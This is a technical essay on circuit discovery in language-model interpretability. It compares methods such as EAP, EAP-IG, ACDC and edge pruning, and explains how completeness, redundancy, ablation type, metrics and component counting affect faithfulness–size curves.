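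EAP with mean ablation does better here than the usual version of EAP-IG, which blends embeddings. But EAP-IG does better on CMD, where lower is better, in 10 of the 11 model-task pairs, often by a lot. For IOI in GPT-2 small, for example, EAP-IG scores 0.03 and EAP with mean ablation 0.29.

This doesn't make CMD wrong, because recovering a circuit and matching a model's behaviour are different things, as earlier comparisons with hand-found circuits showed. The type of ablation may also matter, because MIB evaluates all CMD circuits with interchange ablation, which puts a method that chose its edges with mean ablation at a disadvantage. Still, the InterpBench result makes a low CMD weak evidence that a method has found the right edges. EAP-IG with blended activations is a better candidate for both recovering circuits and matching behaviour, because it has the highest InterpBench score and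 a low CMD on most pairings. However, plain EAP has a lower CMD on Llama-3.1's science questions, with 0.11 against 0.30 on the easy set and 0.18 against 0.37 on the hard one.

### What to report alongside the score

A single score still has clear advantages over a single size. MIB fixed its sizes, data and ablation in advance, so researchers can compare their methods with earlier ones without rerunning everything, and they can't choose the size at which their own method does best. Unlike ACDC's users, they also don't have to tune a threshold for each task. Every method has 99 faithfulness values, from nine circuits for each of 11 pairings, so a table of raw values for ten methods would be hard to read.

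CMD is the better score for a claim about faithfulness, because CPR rewards overshooting. But a paper that recommends a method for finding small circuits should also show the curve, preferably with size on a logarithmic axis so that the circuits below 1% are visible. It should list the faithfulness at those sizes separately, since they have almost no influence on the score. This requires no further experiments, because calculating CMD already produces the nine values.

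Measuring the spread over samples requires more runs. This can take a lot of compute with ACDC, and the whole extraction procedure in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours for three samples per condition. Attribution methods need little compute. Nikankin and colleagues already score every edge on ten resampled datasets to find unstable edges, and building a series of circuits from each set of scores would give ten curves instead of one.

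## Why smaller circuits tend to be less complete

A faithfulness–size curve can't show whether a circuit is complete, because researchers measure faithfulness with everything outside the circuit ablated. If two parts of a model do the same job, a circuit can be faithful with only one of them. Adding the other makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful, so a search that rewards small size will leave it out even though the model uses both.

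### One OR gate and one AND gate

Suppose that two branches of a model carry the values a and b, and that the model's output is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Each branch carries 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The output is 1 unless both branches are corrupted, so this is an OR gate.

Corrupting either a or b alone leaves the output at 1, so patching one branch at a time gives both a score of 0. EAP gives the same result because it multiplies the change in a by the gradient, 1 − b, which is 0 because b is 1 on the clean prompt. A small EAP circuit can therefore omit both branches and fail at the task.

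ACDC keeps one branch. If it tests a first, it removes a because the output doesn't change without it. Removing b would then lower the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead.

Integrated gradients move both branches from 0 to 1 together. When both equal t, the gradient for a is 1 − t, which averages ½ over the path, so each branch gets half the credit. (With the five points that EAP-IG uses, the average would be 0.4.) Both branches can now be included in the circuit, but each ranks below a branch that performs an equally important function alone, so a tight size limit may still exclude them.

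Edge pruning gives the branches masks z_a and z_b, and the output becomes 1 − (1 − z_a)(1 − z_b). Increasing z_a raises the output at a rate of 1 − z_b, and increasing z_b raises it at a rate of 1 − z_a. Suppose z_a has reached 0.8 and z_b has reached 0.6 during training. The rate is then 0.4 for z_a and 0.2 for z_b, while the size penalty pushes equally on both. z_b therefore tends to close, which increases the rate for z_a. Unless the penalty is strong enough to close both masks, training ends with one branch, and the starting values can determine which.

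An AND gate, by contrast, outputs ab, so corrupting either branch lowers the output from 1 to 0. The table scores each branch by the estimated drop in output from corrupting that branch.

| Method | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time patching | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| EAP | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients, whole path | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| ACDC | Keeps one branch | Keeps both |
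| Edge pruning | Keeps one branch | Keeps both |

A circuit fails if it drops one branch of an AND gate, so pressure to keep circuits small mainly affects OR gates, where either branch is enough. Integrated gradients give the same scores for both kinds of gate, so they can't distinguish two interchangeable branches from two indispensable ones.

### Patching in both directions

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to recover both branches of an OR gate. Most discovery methods use noising, which starts from a clean run and corrupts parts of it. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores clean values. When both branches of an OR gate are corrupted, the output is 0, and restoring either one raises it to 1, so denoising finds both. It misses AND gates because restoring only one branch leaves the output at 0.

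The paper adds a third type, the ADDER gate, whose output is a + b. Each branch of an ADDER gate changes the output under both noising and denoising. The researchers therefore run a discovery method with each and compare the two circuits. They label edges found only by noising as AND edges, edges found only by denoising as OR edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges.

Combining the directions takes little extra computation. The ACDC version adds the two increases in KL divergence and compares the sum with τ. The EAP version adds the usual estimate to one that uses the gradient on the corrupted prompt. Apart from a factor of two, this sum matches the simpler alternative to EAP-IG that Hanna and colleagues tried in 2024. The edge pruning version trains two sets of masks separately and averages them.

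The labels depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain many ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and these will be labelled AND. The researchers therefore gave both circuits the same number of edges. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges leading into the same node. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Components can still fall between the types. If one branch alone gives an output of 0.7, the other alone gives 0.6, and both together give 1, the pair is partly redundant and partly additive.

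The researchers tested the combined method on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and edge pruning, on three tasks and with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Ablating a combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than ablating a noising circuit of the same size, so the combined circuits were more complete by this test. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected from the OR gate example. Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and edge pruning but improved clearly for EAP. Denoising alone gave the least faithful circuits.

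The paper also attributes some of the variation between runs to missing OR branches. The researchers made 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that appeared in only one circuit of each pair. For edge pruning on IOI with 1,000 edges, patching in both directions reduced this count by about 90. The reduction was 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Bhaskar and colleagues found that two edge pruning circuits typically shared 50–70% of their combined edges, which means that two circuits of 1,000 edges differ on about 350–670. If the same range applies here, incomplete OR gates explain only 13–25% of the difference between edge pruning circuits.

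Faithfulness is the wrong measure for showing that the researchers' circuits are better than existing ones, because adding the second branch of an OR gate can't improve it. The researchers concede that similar faithfulness makes it hard to show that their circuits are better.

They also matched the gates that ACDC found for IOI to the known heads. Most OR gates received input from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates combined heads with different functions, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head. In this task, the parts that a small circuit omits are therefore mostly duplicates of parts it keeps.

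### Backup heads in the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues discovered this redundancy when they knocked out all three name mover heads. These heads write the answer, yet the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers gave the name "backup name movers" to the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output after the knockout. Before the knockout, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the subject, "John". Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours redundancy.

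A backup differs from the second branch of an OR gate, which carries its signal all the time. Niels and Iván describe a model in which node B₁ does a job and inhibits node B₂, which takes over only if B₁ is ablated. Knocking out B₁ has no effect on the output, as in the OR gate, but B₂ normally contributes nothing. The subset test for completeness still requires the circuit to include B₂, which Niels and Iván call a design decision that one can argue for or against.

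Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a "naive" one to see what the extra heads add. The naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. It has no backup or negative name movers.

| Circuit | Heads | Gap from the model's score | Gaps when random sets or whole groups are removed | Gaps found by greedy search |
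|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full circuit | 26 | 0.46 | Small | Up to 3.09 |
| Naive circuit | 13 | 0.1 | Large | Similarly large |

The naive circuit is both smaller and more faithful than the full circuit. Some of its faithfulness may be luck, because it omits both heads that raise the score and heads that lower it, and these omissions can cancel out. But it is clearly less complete, because the model scores much higher than the naive circuit when random sets or whole groups of heads are removed from both.

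The extra 13 heads make the circuit respond like the model to these simpler knockouts, but not to the worst ones that greedy search found. Those knockout sets mix heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them. Even the larger circuit therefore leaves out components that the model can use as backups, and these results don't identify them.

### Heads that lower the score

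Small circuits also tend to leave out the negative name movers, for a different reason. These heads lower the logit difference, so a search that maximises it tends to drop them. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC never recovered them with that metric, and recovered them with KL divergence only at very low thresholds. Their nine-head IOI circuit includes neither negative name mover, while their 443-edge circuit includes both, along with several heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

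A search that tries to match the model may still remove negative heads. Suppose the model scores 3.56 and a partly pruned circuit scores 2.5. Removing a negative head that subtracts 0.9 raises the circuit's score to 3.4, which is much closer to the model's. The circuit is then smaller and more faithful on average, but it lacks a head that the model uses.

For the same reason, adding a component can make a circuit less faithful. The extreme case is Niels and Iván's example with constant nodes, where A alone does the task but A and +1 together fail. Gao and Gao report a milder case in Qwen3-4B. They kept a chosen set of heads and replaced every other head's output at the final position with its output on another prompt. With 79 heads, the margin for the right label was 0.28 nats below the full model's for one kind of label and 0.47 below for another. With 189 heads, it was 0.89 and 1.26 nats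 above, respectively, so the larger circuit was further from the full model in both cases.

Most of the missing late heads reduce support for the right label on balance, so leaving them out improves the answer. Gao and Gao call the 189-head circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. That is reasonable if a complete circuit only needs what it takes to find the right label, but not if it must include everything that affects the model's choice.

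### Parts that matter on only a few inputs

A component can also have little effect on average but determine the model's answer on particular prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The table shows how often circuits made the same choice as the model under mean ablation.

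| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge pruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |

IOI offers only two names, so a circuit that fails to reproduce one of the model's mistakes gives the right answer. The circuits are more accurate than the model on these prompts, which makes them worse explanations of the model. The largest circuit reproduces the most errors, but it was found with a different method, so size may not be the only reason.

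Zhang and colleagues searched for heads missing from the hand-found circuit and added 63 nodes, each a head at a particular kind of position. On 26,000 new prompts, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 14.2% to 75.1% where the model was wrong and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% where it was right. Random additions with the same structure reached 17–41% agreement on the model's errors.

Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. For example, these heads read from "gave a bone to", and replacing "bone" with "snack" in what they read can change which name the circuit chooses. Such replacements corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The information affects the S-inhibition heads, which were already in the original circuit but lacked some of their inputs.

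An ordinary search for a small circuit would probably not keep these 63 nodes. Adding them made the circuit match the model on 137 more errors but 106 fewer correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts in 26,000. This barely raises average faithfulness but makes the circuit much larger.

Rarity only partly explains what smaller circuits miss. On a set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find a circuit in Gemma-2 were model errors. With 1% of the edges, the circuit reproduced 80.3% of the correct answers but only 54.4% of the errors. Wrong answers often have small margins, so a small change in the logits can reverse them. Comparing right and wrong answers with similar margins narrowed several of the gaps on science questions, but gaps remained for every IOI circuit in the table.

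### Removing the whole circuit

In the removal test, researchers ablate the whole circuit and check that the rest of the model fails. This takes one measurement instead of the millions that Wang and colleagues' subset test would need, but it can miss backup components left out of the circuit.

Suppose a task has two steps. Node A does the first, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the second. The score is 1 if both steps work and 0 otherwise. The circuit {A, B₁} is faithful but leaves out B₂.

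| Removed | Circuit's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| B₁ | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A and B₁ | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the removal test. The circuit passes because the model can't do the task without A, whether or not B₂ is there. In the second row, the subset test reveals the backup. The naive IOI circuit has a similar structure. It contains all four S-inhibition heads, so ablating the whole circuit would probably break the model even with the backup name movers intact.

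The removal test also favours large circuits, because ablating more of the model generally does more damage. Researchers therefore need to compare circuits of equal size, as they did in the experiments with gates.

Another option is to remove the circuit and search again, as *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did in four models. The researchers removed the smallest EAP-IG circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 and reran EAP-IG on the remaining edges. The new circuits had near-zero faithfulness in every model, so the search found no compact backup. The researchers point out that finding a backup might require a different objective, different data or many more edges. The search could also miss a backup that shares an early edge with the removed circuit. In the two-step example, a second search would find nothing after A was removed, even though B₂ remained.

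### Several circuits for one task

If a model contains interchangeable parts, different searches can return different circuits that all work. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternatives with a mask-learning method that rewards a circuit for being accurate, for being small, and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. They set everything outside a circuit to zero and counted an IOI answer as correct if the right name was more probable than the wrong one.

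| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, half as many, though Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits that each had at least 91% accuracy overlapped by 5–11%.

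Both circuits pass the removal test, although they share few edges. This is odd if they are separate mechanisms that work like an OR gate, because removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, and B would then still perform the task. Perhaps the shared edges are essential, or edges outside both circuits interfere with B.

Chen and colleagues then made 20 circuits for IOI, averaging about 930 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20, while the circuits together covered 7,382 edges, or 23% of the model. Without the overlap penalty, 20 runs from different random starting points still had only 20 edges in common. They take the small overlap as evidence against a common core, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, and the 11 shared edges alone reached over 90% accuracy.

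Within those 11 edges, they found a three-edge circuit that answered correctly 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally makes the right answer less likely. A plausible explanation is that the head attends equally to every position because its query and key inputs are set to zero. It would then lower the score of each name once per occurrence, and "John" occurs twice, so "Mary" would end up with the higher score. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a shortcut and is weak evidence of how the intact model does the task.

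Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three edges from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole IOI task, but they did find good circuits for each of the two name orders separately ("Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John"). Whether an edge looks indispensable can therefore depend on how broadly the researcher defines the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also points out that the usual methods average scores over all the examples and return one circuit, so they can't reveal that the model handles some examples differently.

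The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how closely they have to match the model. When Chen and colleagues trained edge pruning only to give the right IOI answer, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When they trained it to match the model's whole output distribution, the least similar pair shared 34%. The stricter criterion ruled out many alternatives, but not all. ACDC's circuits also changed when Chen and colleagues varied only the order in which it tested heads within each layer.

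They argue that these circuits differ from backups because they are present during normal operation. However, a circuit that works when everything else is set to zero may not be one that the full model relies on. Their own theoretical argument adds to this doubt. A model has so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets will have nearly the same total effect on the output, and these would give the same answers even if the model did not contain several separate mechanisms. Their other claim, that researchers should describe a discovered circuit as one valid realisation among many, is well supported. Calling something "the IOI circuit" suggests that it is the only one, which none of these methods establishes.

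### What is enough and what the model uses

A small sufficient circuit is a legitimate answer to what is enough for a behaviour. In the naive IOI circuit, 13 heads and the MLP layers can predict the right name about as well as the whole model. Someone who wants to understand one way of doing the task may not need eight spare heads as well, especially if those heads do little until another part of the model breaks.

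The same circuit doesn't reliably show what the model uses. Removing the three name movers to disable the behaviour would barely change it. The circuit also gives little help in explaining the model's errors, because it usually chooses the right name when the model chooses the wrong one. For these purposes, a complete circuit is more useful despite its extra size. Chang and Bergen argue that researchers need to test both sufficiency and necessity, because ablating a circuit in the full model doesn't show that it can do the task alone.

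If the model has no redundancy and the circuit has to match it exactly, the smallest faithful circuit is also complete. This is because, with only AND and ADDER gates, every branch that affects the behaviour is needed for faithfulness. Chang and Bergen's results may come close to this case. In Pythia-1B, they looked for parameters that predict the next token from the current one alone. A set containing 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings closely reproduced those predictions (a correlation of 0.96). In the models they tested, ablating such sets badly damaged the full model's predictions.

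In practice, researchers accept circuits whose output falls somewhat short of the model's, so a smaller circuit can be less complete even when the model has no redundancy. Suppose ten branches each contribute 0.1 to a total output of 1, and a circuit counts as faithful if it reaches 0.9. The smallest faithful circuit has nine branches, and there are ten equally good circuits of that size, each leaving out a different branch that the model uses.

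## How measurement choices move the curve

The ablation method also affects how many of those ten branches a faithful circuit needs, even when the model and threshold stay the same, because it determines what a removed branch outputs. Under zero ablation, the circuit needs nine branches to reach 0.9. If mean ablation leaves each removed branch with an output of 0.05, eight are enough, because the two removed branches still contribute 0.1 in total. If each branch outputs −0.1 on the corrupted prompt, the circuit needs all ten under interchange ablation.

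Subtracting the empty circuit's score, as in Marks and colleagues' ratio, solves the problem in this example. A circuit with k branches then has a faithfulness of k/10 under all three kinds of ablation. This works only because the branches' contributions add up. In a real model, later components respond to the replacement values, so the kind of ablation can change the shape of a curve and even which method's curve is better.

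### Retesting the indirect object circuit

Miller and colleagues identify six choices behind every ablation test. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what replacement value to use, and which token positions to ablate. They also decide whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean values in a corrupted one, and whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each used a different combination.

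The figure of 87% for the IOI circuit comes from one such combination. Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with averages, except at the positions where a head belongs to the circuit. In 2024, Miller and colleagues changed this test in several ways:

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use interchange ablation instead of averages | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating heads |
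| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more sentences | Higher with each increase |
| Use only sentences that name the repeated person first ("John and Mary … John") | Higher than with the other name order |

The first change, from ablating whole heads to ablating edges, poses the biggest problem for the circuit. Wang and colleagues describe the circuit as a set of connections between groups of heads, but ablating whole heads leaves every connection among its 26 heads in place. An edge test cuts the connections that the circuit doesn't include. The score rises when they are cut, so on balance they must lower it, and the circuit as described scores higher than the full model.

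For the Docstring circuit, switching from heads to edges lowered the score with interchange ablation and raised it with mean ablation.

Miller and colleagues recommend ablating edges if the circuit is made of edges, and ablating by position if it specifies positions. They think neither mean ablation nor interchange ablation is correct in general.

### What replaces the ablated parts

The replacement value also determines how well an empty circuit does. In one of Miller and colleagues' tests, Pythia-2.8B had to name an athlete's sport from three options. With the whole model mean-ablated, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. With interchange ablation it was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always featured an athlete from a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The published circuit also scored 0% with interchange ablation. (Its discoverers wanted to locate where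 the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

Suppose another circuit gets 60% of the answers right and the full model gets 90%. The circuit's faithfulness ratio is 0.47 if the empty circuit scores 33%, but 0.67 if the empty circuit scores 0%.

A mismatch between ablations also explains why ACDC recovered the circuits of the two compiled programs with zero ablation but not with interchange ablation. Miller and colleagues point out that the reference circuits contain the edges needed under zero ablation. In the program that outputs the proportion of x's, one such edge carries only token positions, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, but ACDC is right to drop the edge under interchange ablation, which leaves the information intact.

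Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuits as the edges needed under interchange ablation, and adapted subnetwork probing and HISP to select edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. The smaller reference is correct if the task treats token positions as given; otherwise, the larger one is. For IOI, they similarly suggest mean ablation if the circuit should explain only which name comes next, and zero ablation if it should also include how the model knows that a name comes next.

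Even two averages can give opposite results. Gao and Gao first tested their circuit for labelling sentences by replacing all other heads' outputs at the final position with averages over ordinary text. These were the margins for the right label in Qwen3-4B:

| Heads kept | Rare words as labels | Symbols as labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.13 | 0.55 |
| The 67 named heads | −0.79 | −0.88 |
| 67 random heads | −0.83 | −0.79 |
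| None | −0.82 | −0.81 |

A faithfulness–size curve measured this way would be nearly flat from 0 to 67 heads, however well the researchers chose them. Gao and Gao explain that the test replaced about a thousand heads with values far from their usual outputs, which gave the late layers an input unlike any they had received before.

They then took the replacement values from task prompts with the same pair of labels. With these values, the 79-head circuit described earlier kept margins of 0.67 and 0.27, compared with 0.16 and −0.10 for random heads. An earlier version of the test mixed prompts with different labels, which moved some results by up to a nat.

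Changing the ablation method can also move a circuit's score from below the full model's to above it. With meaningful words as labels, Gao and Gao's final set of 189 heads kept 94% of the part of the margin that follows the prompt's examples when tested with interchange ablation, and 134% with mean ablation.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that presents CircuitKIT, compared six methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. They measured the faithfulness ratio of each circuit with two kinds of ablation:

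| Method | Interchange ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| CD-T (traces relevant parts of activations forward) | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| IBCircuit (learns masks) | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Switching from interchange ablation to zero ablation moves EAP-GP from a tie for first to fifth, and CD-T from fourth to first. In a separate test, Seth and colleagues found a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a Qwen model. Its faithfulness was 0.85 with interchange ablation but −2.61 with zero ablation, because the isolated circuit then leaned towards complying. Zero ablation may be the less natural test, but if a paper reported only one of these scores, readers would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

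### The metric and the order of averaging

Changing the metric can reverse a ranking even when the ablation stays the same. Suppose that the full model and two circuits give these probabilities for the next word, with the relative probabilities of all other words unchanged:

| | "Mary" | "John" | Other words | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 3.56 | 0 |
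| Circuit A | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.56 | 0.27 |
| Circuit B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.83 | 0.006 |

Logit difference makes A perfect and gives B only 80% of the model's score, while KL divergence makes B much the better circuit.

Metrics don't always disagree this much. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) generated many circuits for three tasks and found that KL divergence correlated strongly with how often a circuit's answer differed from the model's. But both measures compare the circuit with the model's own output, while logit difference compares only the logits of two words.

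When faithfulness is a ratio, researchers also have to decide whether to average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 0.1, and a circuit's are 4 and 1. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5/3.05, or 82%. Averaging the per-prompt ratios gives 533%, because the second prompt's ratio is 10.

Wang and colleagues got their 87% by averaging over prompts before taking the ratio of the circuit's performance to the model's. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the ratios for each prompt instead gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit, and that a few prompts had ratios of tens of thousands of percent. Scores varied widely even among ordinary prompts, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many individual prompts.

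Two papers that both follow Marks and colleagues define faithfulness differently. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides one average by another, while *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* averages the ratios for individual sentences. The second paper reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for the garden-path circuit, which the researchers attribute to missing features that favour the wrong reading. However, with only 24 sentences of each type, one or two sentences with small denominators could also have raised the average considerably.

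### Heads, neurons and features

The horizontal axis depends on what researchers count as a component. In the sentence-processing study, the components were sparse autoencoder features, and the researchers kept every feature whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. They did this in two models and for two types of sentence. The first type resembles "The guitarist knew the song", where "the song" could be the object of "knew" or the start of a new clause. The second resembles "After the politician signed the bill".

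| Model | "The guitarist knew the song" | "After the politician signed the bill" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.20 (155 features) | 3.48 (65 features) |
| Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) | 0.07 | 0.23 |

As the threshold fell, faithfulness approached 1 slowly and sometimes moved away from it. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many for the researchers to label by hand. Adding a feature can raise or lower the score because the feature can support either reading.

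These counts also omit features that the circuits need. When testing faithfulness, the researchers left on all the features in the earliest layers, whether or not they passed the threshold. Many of these features detect a word that occurs in only one sentence, so their average effect is too small to pass. The exemption is reasonable, but it means 65 features are not enough to run the circuit on their own.

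"Neuron" can mean different things too. By default, CircuitKIT treats each number that an MLP layer writes to the residual stream as a neuron. It can instead use the layer's hidden units, which is the more common meaning. This choice accounts for the hundredfold difference in circuit size mentioned earlier, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports. Hidden units gave the smaller circuits. The researchers suggest this is because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which encourages individual units to carry distinct information. A few hidden units also had much larger attribution scores than the rest, so a short list of units covered more of the total effect.

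With integrated gradients, the hidden-unit circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features, but the gap disappeared when the researchers switched to RelP. The result of comparing units therefore depends on the attribution method, and vice versa.

The earlier figure of about 200 hidden units with RelP counts a unit once for each token position where the circuit uses it. When the researchers selected edges between hidden units instead, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. Both circuits are sparse by their own measure, but the second has far more parts to study.

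Faithfulness can also change with the size of the components, even when the circuit keeps the same share of them. Seth and colleagues kept 70% of the components of Llama-3.2-1B for IOI, defining components first as heads and MLP layers and then as neurons. Under zero ablation, EAP-IG's faithfulness fell from 0.35 to 0.24, and EAP's fell from 0.22 to −0.35. Under interchange ablation, EAP-IG's faithfulness was 1.00 in both cases.

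### One circuit, two sizes

Even researchers who agree to count edges can get different totals. Counting each connection into a head once, instead of separately as query, key and value, would reduce GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges to 11,611. Suppose that one circuit contains 100 connections into heads and uses each in all three ways, while another contains 300 connections and uses each only as a query:

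| | Three edges per connection | One edge per connection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 connections, each used three ways | 300 edges (0.9%) | 100 edges (0.9%) |
| 300 connections, each used one way | 300 edges (0.9%) | 300 edges (2.6%) |

The circuits are equally large by the first count, but the second is three times as large by the other.

Different software can also count different numbers of edges for the same computation. Miller and colleagues' library, AutoCircuit, leaves out two kinds of bookkeeping edges that ACDC's original code includes. Miller and colleagues therefore matched circuits by the proportion of edges kept, instead of the number, when they compared the two programs' speed.

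Disconnected edges are another source of disagreement. When Hanna and colleagues deleted them, EAP's 1,000-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement shrank to 807 edges. The circuit performs the same with or without the other 193, so it could be plotted at either 3.1% or 2.5% of the model's edges. If one paper plots the number of edges requested and another plots the number that remain, the second paper's method will appear to need fewer edges.

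A benchmark that accepts both edges and neurons needs a common scale for circuit size. One option is to weight each edge by the share of the sending node's neurons that the circuit keeps. Suppose a circuit keeps 96 of the 3,072 hidden units in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, along with ten of the layer's outgoing edges. These count as ten edges without the weighting and about 0.3 with it. The weighted count is lower because the circuit leaves out most of the layer's neurons, but a reader still has ten connections to explain.

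### Prompts and repeated samples

Changing the prompts can change both the circuit and its score. Wu and colleagues searched for circuits separately for each sentence template because they found that different templates activate distinct circuits. A single curve for a mixture of templates may therefore average over several mechanisms. Within a template, CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, which suggests that some of the instability comes from the scoring method, not just the data.

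Méloux and colleagues patched edges in GPT-2 small one at a time and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the average. A few prompts can therefore determine whether a circuit includes an edge near the cut-off.

Researchers ran EAP-IG on varied datasets, using GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share, divided by the number that appear in either.

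| How the data varied | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same prompts, with repeats | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the prompts with repeats changes the circuit more than paraphrasing them, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that each resample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. The last row is also hard to compare with the others because it leaves out subject–verb agreement, whose prompts the researchers did not paraphrase. In the one model for which the main text gives a breakdown, circuits for that task disagreed with the model about 75% of the time, so the omission probably makes paraphrasing look less harmful.

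Méloux and colleagues also varied EAP-IG's settings on the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. One change of settings reduced the overlap to 0.086, which they describe as almost no overlap. But the two circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so they must have shared three edges. Even if the larger circuit had contained every edge of the smaller one, the overlap would have been only 0.36.

Changing only the ablation, from mean to interchange, reduced the circuit from 28 edges to 16. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.571, or 16/28, so the larger circuit contains all 16 edges of the smaller one. The two circuits disagreed with the model almost equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. In this case, the ablation changed the circuit's size much more than its content or accuracy.

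Large circuits overlap substantially even by chance. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three samples of data for each of two tasks in six models, and found that the resulting circuits had average overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92. But these circuits kept 70% of the components, and two random circuits of that size would have an overlap of about 0.7/1.3, or 0.54. For circuits that keep 1% of the components, the chance overlap is only 0.005.

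Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This standard would be demanding for a circuit of 20 edges but fairly easy for one that contains most of the model. Researchers therefore need a separate stability curve that plots overlap against circuit size and marks the chance level.

Methods can disagree even when their circuits are the same size. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, same-size circuits from EAP-IG and ACDC had an overlap of 0.60 in Pythia-70M and 0.28 in Pythia-1.4B.

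### What two comparable curves have in common

To compare two discovery methods, researchers should evaluate both sets of circuits with the same test prompts, the same metric and order of averaging, and the same ablation, including the data used to compute any averages and the token positions affected. They should measure size on the same graph, after removing disconnected edges. If some components are included without counting toward size, they should be the same for both circuits.

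Published scores rarely meet all these conditions, but the circuits can still be useful. If a paper lists the edges of each circuit, other researchers can run those circuits in their own set-up without repeating the search. They can't do this reliably when a circuit exists only as a description, because a description can be converted into edges in different ways, as happened with the IOI circuit.

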